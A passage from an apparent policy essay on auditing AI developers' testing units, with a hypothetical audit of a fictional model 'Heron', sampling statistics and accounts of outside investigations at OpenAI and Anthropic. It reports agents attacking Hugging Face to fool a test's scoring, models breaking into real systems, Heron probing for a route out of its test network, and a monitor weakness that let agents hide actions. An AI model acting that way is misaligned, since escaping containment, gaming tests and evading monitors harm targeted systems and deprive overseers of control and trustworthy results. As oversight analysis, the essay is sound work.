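OpenAI also has to decide which board its internal auditors would report to. The company's board is separate from the Foundation's, and OpenAI's agreements with the states require the company's board to have an audit and risk committee, which is where internal auditors would normally report. For audits of the testing unit, the Foundation's committee is the better choice because it has a duty only to OpenAI's mission and can stop a release. The auditors could send the same report to both committees.

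Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which the company disclosed in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 for its stock-market listing, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The committee's two members are Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan comes from an industry that is used to inspections. When he joined the board, Anthropic wrote that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines.

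Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct power than its reputation suggests. Special shares let its five trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. Their majority is also conditional. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust elects three of seven directors alone, while the seventh, who could break a tie, needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi added that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He thought the Trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

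If the directors ignored an audit that found problems in the testing unit, the Trust could replace some of them, but only if it knew about the audit. The auditors should therefore send every report to the trustees and the board at the same time.

No leading developer appears to have disclosed an internal audit of its testing unit, though some may have done one privately. The nearest published example is a 2025 review by Anthropic's stress-testing team of the company's report on whether its models might sabotage its work. The team's safety researchers were reviewing an argument about risk, not how a unit ran its tests. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings and suggest better procedures. Management was investigating after the harm had occurred, whereas an internal auditor would ideally have found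 the weaknesses in the spring.

### An audit of Heron's testers

Suppose Heron's developer audits its testing unit for the first quarter of 2027. Gomez and colleagues' sample plan allows 100 working days to audit a company's cyber capability tests, or about seven weeks for three people.

The auditors begin by making their own list of tests, because the unit's register of approvals won't include a test that nobody approved. They use records that the unit doesn't control: the computing department's log of every job that ran a model with reduced safeguards, and the finance department's record of payments to contractors. They find 64 tests, 61 of which are in the register.

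One of the missing tests ran under a standing approval that had lapsed when a new model arrived. A contractor ran another, which a research manager had paid for from his own budget. Nobody can explain the last, a two-hour run at night under the login of a tester who was on leave. A colleague might have borrowed the password, or someone might have used the model without permission to get help with an attack, so the auditors call the head of security and the chair of the board's committee that day instead of waiting for their report.

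They then choose 20 tests to trace from beginning to end. These are the three without approvals, six that had an outside connection, five in which staff had dismissed an alarm, and six picked at random from the rest. One of the tests with a dismissed alarm is Heron's attempt to take over a simulated network.

| Record | What the auditors find |
|---|---|
| Approval form | Permission for 30 runs of snapshot 14 within 14 days, ending early if the model changes |
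| Computing log | 34 runs; the last four used snapshot 15, after the approval had ended |
| Network log | In run 17, Heron tried to reach an unlisted address, and the gateway blocked it |
| On-call record | The tester running the test dismissed the alarm after four minutes, without giving a reason or getting a second signature |
| Security department's copy of the transcript | Heron had worked out that the tool server might lead outside, and was looking for a way through |
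| Capabilities Report | Heron succeeded in 9 of 30 runs; the report omits the four runs on snapshot 15, three of which succeeded |

The testers may have left out the last four runs for an honest reason, since they had no permission to make them. But the people deciding on Heron's release saw a 30% success rate and didn't know that a newer version had succeeded three times out of four. Four runs are too few to establish a new rate, but enough to justify a proper test of snapshot 15.

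The auditors also work backwards from the Capabilities Report, picking numbers and asking for the runs behind them, which would reveal any result without evidence. They compare the digital fingerprint of the model the testers examined with that of the model customers will get. An engineer from outside the unit also tries to reach the internet from inside the test environment, because a log of past runs can't show an open connection that no model has tried.

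The head of the testing unit can add a reply to the audit report but can't change it. Each finding gets an owner and a deadline. For the unapproved tests, the auditors ask the head of computing to change the system within 30 days so that it blocks any job with reduced safeguards that lacks a valid approval number. On day 31, they return to check the change by trying to start such a job.

### Why a random sample misses rare harm

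Auditors often check a random sample of records, which works well for finding common mistakes. If one approval in five lacks a second signature, a random sample of 30 approvals has a 99.9% chance of including at least one such approval. Sampling works very badly for finding serious harm, because serious harm is usually rare.

A small random sample of runs is likely to miss rare incidents. Anthropic's July review of 141,006 runs identified six in which a model had broken into real systems. If an auditor had instead read a random 1% of the runs, or about 1,410, each of the six would have had a 99% chance of being left out. The chance that the sample included any of them would have been about 6% (1 − 0.99⁶).

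To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor has to reduce the chance of missing all six to 5%. If *f* is the fraction of runs in the sample:

(1 − *f*)⁶ = 0.05

1 − *f* = 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.607

*f* ≈ 0.393

The auditor would need to read about 55,400 of the 141,006 runs (39.3%) to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six runs involved in the incidents. At ten minutes each, that would take one person about five years. Even then, the auditor might find only one of the three incidents, because four of the six runs involved the same company. A 95% chance of finding at least one run from each incident would require reading about 137,400 runs, nearly all of them.

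A clean sample is also weak evidence that nothing went wrong. If 298 of the 141,006 runs had been affected, a random 1% sample would still have had a 5% chance of missing all of them. An auditor who reads 1,410 harmless transcripts can therefore say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 300 runs were bad, and each of those could have harmed someone.

The auditor can do far better by looking where harm is likely. All six affected runs used test environments from an outside contractor. If, say, 10,000 of the runs had used such environments, reading 1,410 of those would have given about a 60% chance of finding an affected run, for the same work. Checking the environments would be better still, because there are far fewer of them than runs and an engineer can test each one for an open connection in minutes.

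Computers can also search the complete network logs of every run for outside traffic, which would flag all six affected runs because each reached the internet. An AI reviewer can then read the transcripts for behaviour that the network logs don't show. If it wrongly flags one run in 200, people will have about 700 transcripts to read, which would take one person roughly three weeks.

The automated reviewer needs auditing too. Its mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since if it accepts a model's claim in one run that the target is simulated, it may accept that claim in all six. The auditors should plant altered transcripts of known break-ins and count how many it catches. They should also read a few hundred randomly chosen transcripts that it passed, because these may contain a kind of misconduct that nobody told it to look for.

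None of this finds harm in runs that never reach the reviewer. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a whole batch. The auditors in the Heron example therefore begin with the computing log and the contractors' invoices, and they should compare the number of runs in those records with the number the reviewer has processed.

### Objections to internal audit

Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. Schuett acknowledged this and suggested teaching some auditors about AI and training some AI governance specialists as auditors. The shortage is a problem when auditors must judge whether a biology test was well designed, but much less so for most of the Heron audit, where they mainly compared dates, counted runs and checked signatures. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to thezvi, so it could surely spare a handful for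 this work. An engineer who moves from the testing unit to internal audit should wait at least a year before auditing work they helped to design.

A stronger objection is that auditors would spread dangerous information. Each additional person who can open a transcript containing a working attack could leak it or lose a password. But auditors can do most of their work without such material, because approvals, network logs and alarm records usually show whether testers followed the rules. When auditors need a dangerous transcript, Gomez and colleagues suggest a secure room or computer with no internet connection, no way to copy files and a log of everything the auditor opens. For a biology test, one cleared specialist could read the transcript and answer the auditors' questions about it. If the company still refuses access, the auditors should tell the board which tests they couldn't examine.

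The objection I find hardest to answer would be false assurance, if directors relaxed after receiving a clean report.

Schuett, drawing on research about outside auditors, worries that a company may care more about being seen to have an audit than about what the auditors find. Boeing had documented procedures for building the 737 MAX, but auditors later found that staff had systematically failed to follow them, which the auditors would have missed if they had read only the procedures.

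A board can guard against false assurance by testing its auditors. Once a year, the committee could have an engineer start a harmless test without approval and see whether the auditors find it. It should also ask the auditors to list everything they did not check and explain why. If that list includes every test run by a contractor, the directors know that a clean report does not cover the kind of test that went wrong at Anthropic.

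## Outside investigators and evaluators working inside the company

An internal auditor can see most of what happens in a company but normally reports the findings only to the board. People outside the company, including those whose systems a test has damaged, need someone who can examine its records and publish the findings. An outside investigator can do this only if the company grants access to those records, and so far the company has usually chosen the investigator too.

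### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed outside inquiry into a test that went wrong concerned the break-in at Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July 2026 and planned to spend two days in its offices. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days, and they published on 26 August. Six of the questions resembled ones METR had proposed for such inquiries a day before the agreement. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour.

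The extra visits improved the evidence considerably. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted in their drafts that the evidence had gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen more systematically, through a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. To check for missing agents, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They concluded that their set covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Any outsider who receives a company's selection of records should try a similar check against a second source.

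The investigators took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Their main addition to OpenAI's account was that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how to fool the test's scoring program, and less to steal the answers.

OpenAI could redact anything non-public except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times in their private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, so they paraphrased others. They stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers can't verify that statement, but three named researchers made it, and their reputations could suffer if it were false.

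The investigators thought the access set a strong precedent. They valued being able to start while OpenAI was still working out what had happened, and having its staff answer questions and collect extra data during a busy period. They also acknowledged a conflict of interest, because METR needs good relations with developers, and a company that reads a harsh report on a competitor may decide not to invite investigators in. They wrote that this had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stood by their conclusions. Any investigator who depends on invitations will face the same pressure.

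### An inquiry into agents, not staff

The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, how well OpenAI had investigated it, or whether the planned remedies were adequate. It also did not cover the message boards that agents had used in training since May. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, so they could not confirm its contents.

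The investigators examined a period starting on 26 June, one day before OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. But they were asked almost entirely about what the agents did and why, so the reasons for that advice were out of scope. In answer to the seventh question, which came closest to the testing unit's own conduct, they found that the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour, because perhaps 30–40% of its tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. They were not asked who should have noticed this before OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of its employees' decisions.

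METR had wanted a broader inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it proposed that investigators be able to run the models involved, recreate the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. METR acknowledged this could take weeks or months. In six days, the investigators got the transcripts and interviews, but they could not run the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. They also did not study whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

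They also had too little time to read everything themselves. Their AI assistants produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and Greenblatt later wrote that the output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

In a separate exercise that overlapped with this inquiry, one researcher each from METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August, with access to its code and documentation. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the repairs.

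The two researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The researchers had agreed not to disclose where OpenAI had redacted it. They had deeper access than the Hugging Face investigators but much less freedom to publish. Accepting limits on publication in return for access may be fair when the details concern an unrepaired weakness, but it makes much less sense once the company has fixed it.

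### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company as part of a proposal to slow AI development. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said embedded evaluators could watch models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. With this access, they could check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, look for blind spots and report incidents. An evaluator with those duties could ask an on-call engineer why a test had continued after an alarm, which the investigators at OpenAI had no mandate to do.

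On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's work is to include red-teaming models, testing their safeguards and assessing whether they behave as intended. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet settled what information embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

METR has since received the fullest access. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it wanted to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of evaluators. Six METR employees now have desks, company computers and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories,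 and METR may publicly criticise the redactions without revealing the redacted material. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits.

These terms followed hard bargaining. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators published, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Anthropic is also reasonably worried about its secrets reaching competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the METR team works separately even from METR colleagues who are helping Anthropic on other projects.

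Anthropic has created three levels of access for outside evaluators. Those at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and don't need permission, though Anthropic can make redactions, which they can dispute. METR is the only evaluator at the top level, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report at the lowest level. Readers need to know an evaluator's level to interpret its silence, because if SecureBio publishes nothing, it may have found nothing or Anthropic may have refused permission.

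Anthropic compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the comparison is imperfect. It is imperfect because a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't dismiss them.

By 5 November, METR had published reviews of two sections of the August Risk Report, one on misaligned behaviour and one on automated research. Both sections concern the models' risks more than how Anthropic's testers run their tests. METR's separate inquiry into Anthropic's cyber incidents, still unpublished in late November, is a better test of the arrangement.

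### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI set out its plans in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). She wanted assessors to examine OpenAI's safety cases, including whether teams had followed the conditions attached to them. That would be very useful for a testing unit. If the company had justified a test by promising continuous monitoring, an assessor could check whether anyone had monitored it.

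The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is narrower. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months assessing whether models might work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful actions. Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

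These projects are worthwhile and their assessors are capable, but, as thezvi pointed out, none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the most useful part of the September document. OpenAI also conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment was less extensive than METR had proposed. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though OpenAI's testing unit may run those models with the fewest safeguards.

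Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This seriously limits any investigation of how staff handled an alarm, because engineers often discuss alarms in chat long before anyone writes a report. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, also objected that the company can approve individual members of some assessment teams. A company needs some right to refuse an assessor, for example one who has just accepted a job at a competitor, but it should have to give a reason that the assessor can publish.

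The September document also gives developers time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a weakness that an attacker could use, as long as the delay has a fixed end, as it does when Project Zero reports a software flaw. There is no similar reason to delay a finding that testers launched a test without approval, because nobody could use it in an attack.

### Paying the evaluator

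Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic defended direct payment by citing urgency but said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". They wrote that, at a minimum, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that an evaluator should not accept payment that depends on its findings.

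Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's evaluation fees, and nothing public suggests that those fees depend on its findings. But an Accenture executive who reads a damaging draft may well think about the joint business, even if nobody at Anthropic mentions it. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Accenture will also evaluate other developers. That should make it less dependent on Anthropic's evaluation fees, but it could leave Accenture judging its business partner's competitors.

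METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. It is fair to ask METR to disclose those ties, but they are a weaker conflict of interest than Accenture's, because Anthropic has no contract with METR's donors that it could threaten to cancel.

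Donations may not be enough, however. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture averages $200 million a year, and several other developers also need evaluators. If non-profits can't do all the work, somebody has to pay commercial firms to do the rest.

A pooled fund would be the best solution. Each developer would pay a fixed contribution, and a body that the developers don't control would choose and pay the evaluators. Until one exists, a developer could fix the fee for two years and pay it in advance. The evaluator could then deliver an unfavorable report in the first month without losing the rest of the fee, although it might still worry about renewal.

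The open letter's minimum conditions don't specify who selects the evaluator. A company with several independent candidates can choose the one it expects to be most lenient. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. Rotating evaluators every few years would help with both problems, though each new team would need time to learn the company's systems.

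### Audits that state how far to trust them

In January, before the year's incidents, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed more regular scrutiny. Auditors would use confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until 2024, wrote the paper with dozens of co-authors. Some of them work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might carry out such audits, so they have a stake in the proposal as well as expertise.

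The proposal covers the whole company because a model can look safe on its own while the systems and decisions around it are dangerous. In Anthropic's incidents, for example, an assessor who examined only the model would not have found the open internet connection in the contractor's test environment.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. They want auditors' access to grow with the level and scope of the audit. This access could include the internals of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. The last column of the table below applies the levels to Heron's fictional testing unit, which ran 64 tests but had only 61 in its register of approvals.

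| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What an auditor could say about Heron's testers |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited time, usually with one system; relies heavily on information the company provides | All 61 tests in the register had an approval |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information about the whole company; relies less on its statements | The computing log and payment records show three more tests, which had no valid approval |
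| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust; not yet feasible | The records themselves are probably complete, because auditors tested how the company produces them |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks designed to withstand deception; not yet feasible | Nobody could have hidden a significant unapproved test |

The paper describes AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. It calls for the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. For a testing unit, AAL-2 is the lowest level worth paying for, since an AAL-1 audit would miss the three unregistered tests. METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than the Hugging Face investigation did, although neither was officially assigned a level.

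Auditors would also state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse if they changed. An audit of Heron's test network might lapse when the developer hired a new contractor or tested a more capable model. Serious incidents would trigger extra reviews. The company could correct factual errors in the report, and its board would receive the full version even if the public saw a shorter one.

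Auditors need rules to audit against. Financial auditors have detailed rules for accounts, but until recently there were none for running a dangerous test. The October guide from NIST, NSA and CISA and Anthropic's conditions for its outside testers are a start. A developer could adopt both as its own policy now, so that an auditor could identify any rules its testers broke.

Audits cost more at higher levels of assurance, and few people can do them. A smaller developer might reasonably begin with an AAL-2 audit of only its riskiest tests, as long as the published summary doesn't imply that the auditors examined the rest.

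### Who can make a company answer

Government testers depend on a developer's cooperation, though not on its fees. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that the company works voluntarily with the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its UK counterpart. Even so, in 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's testers first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent and produced an attack that worked about half the time.

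CAISI thus doesn't rely on OpenAI for money, but it still needs OpenAI's consent. It is also part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry and whose political leaders could change what CAISI tests or publishes. Government testers can cause harm too, as UK AISI's July test did, so they need outside review as much as companies do.

In autumn 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its November programme as part of keeping the accord. thezvi finds this claim plausible, even though the programme falls well short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. If he is right, a developer can satisfy the accord without letting anyone examine how its testing unit behaves.

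The table compares the outsiders by the powers they have.

| | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who can publish | Who can compel evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off investigation (METR and Redwood at OpenAI) | The investigators' own organisations; OpenAI supplied credits | Both sides by agreement; OpenAI chose the dates | The investigators, after OpenAI's redactions | Nobody |
| Embedded evaluator | METR uses its own funds; Anthropic pays Accenture | Broad for METR at Anthropic; negotiated for each assessment at OpenAI | METR without Anthropic's approval; lowest-level evaluators only with it | Nobody |
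| Periodic audit, as proposed | Probably the developer, until another system exists | The auditor, within a standard process | A summary for the public and a full report for the board | Nobody, unless a law requires audits |
| Government tester (CAISI) | Taxpayers | CAISI and the developer by agreement | CAISI, within the terms of the agreement | Nobody, while the agreements are voluntary |

The last column is nearly the same in every row. If a developer refuses to hand over its on-call records, these outsiders can at most say so publicly or leave.

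Regulators and courts can do more. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, has opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers, according to Tom's Guide. The commission can order companies to produce documents and testimony. It could, for example, compare a developer's statements to customers about its testing with the testers' records. But it mainly looks at whether companies deceive or mistreat people in the market, so it may never ask who approved a particular test.

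California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers could demand internal messages and question employees under oath. This process is slow and makes people at the company more cautious about what they write down, but it may be how the public learns why OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June.

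A developer that wants a faster answer can give outside evaluators contractual rights. The agreement should cover the testing unit's conduct, including approvals, dismissed alarms and restarts. It should let the evaluator choose which runs to examine from a complete list and read the chat messages about them. If the company refuses a request, the evaluator should be able to take it to the board's safety committee within two days, and publish the refusal if the committee upholds it. The agreement should take effect before any incident, because a company negotiating in the week after a break-in has a strong reason to limit the questions to its agents.
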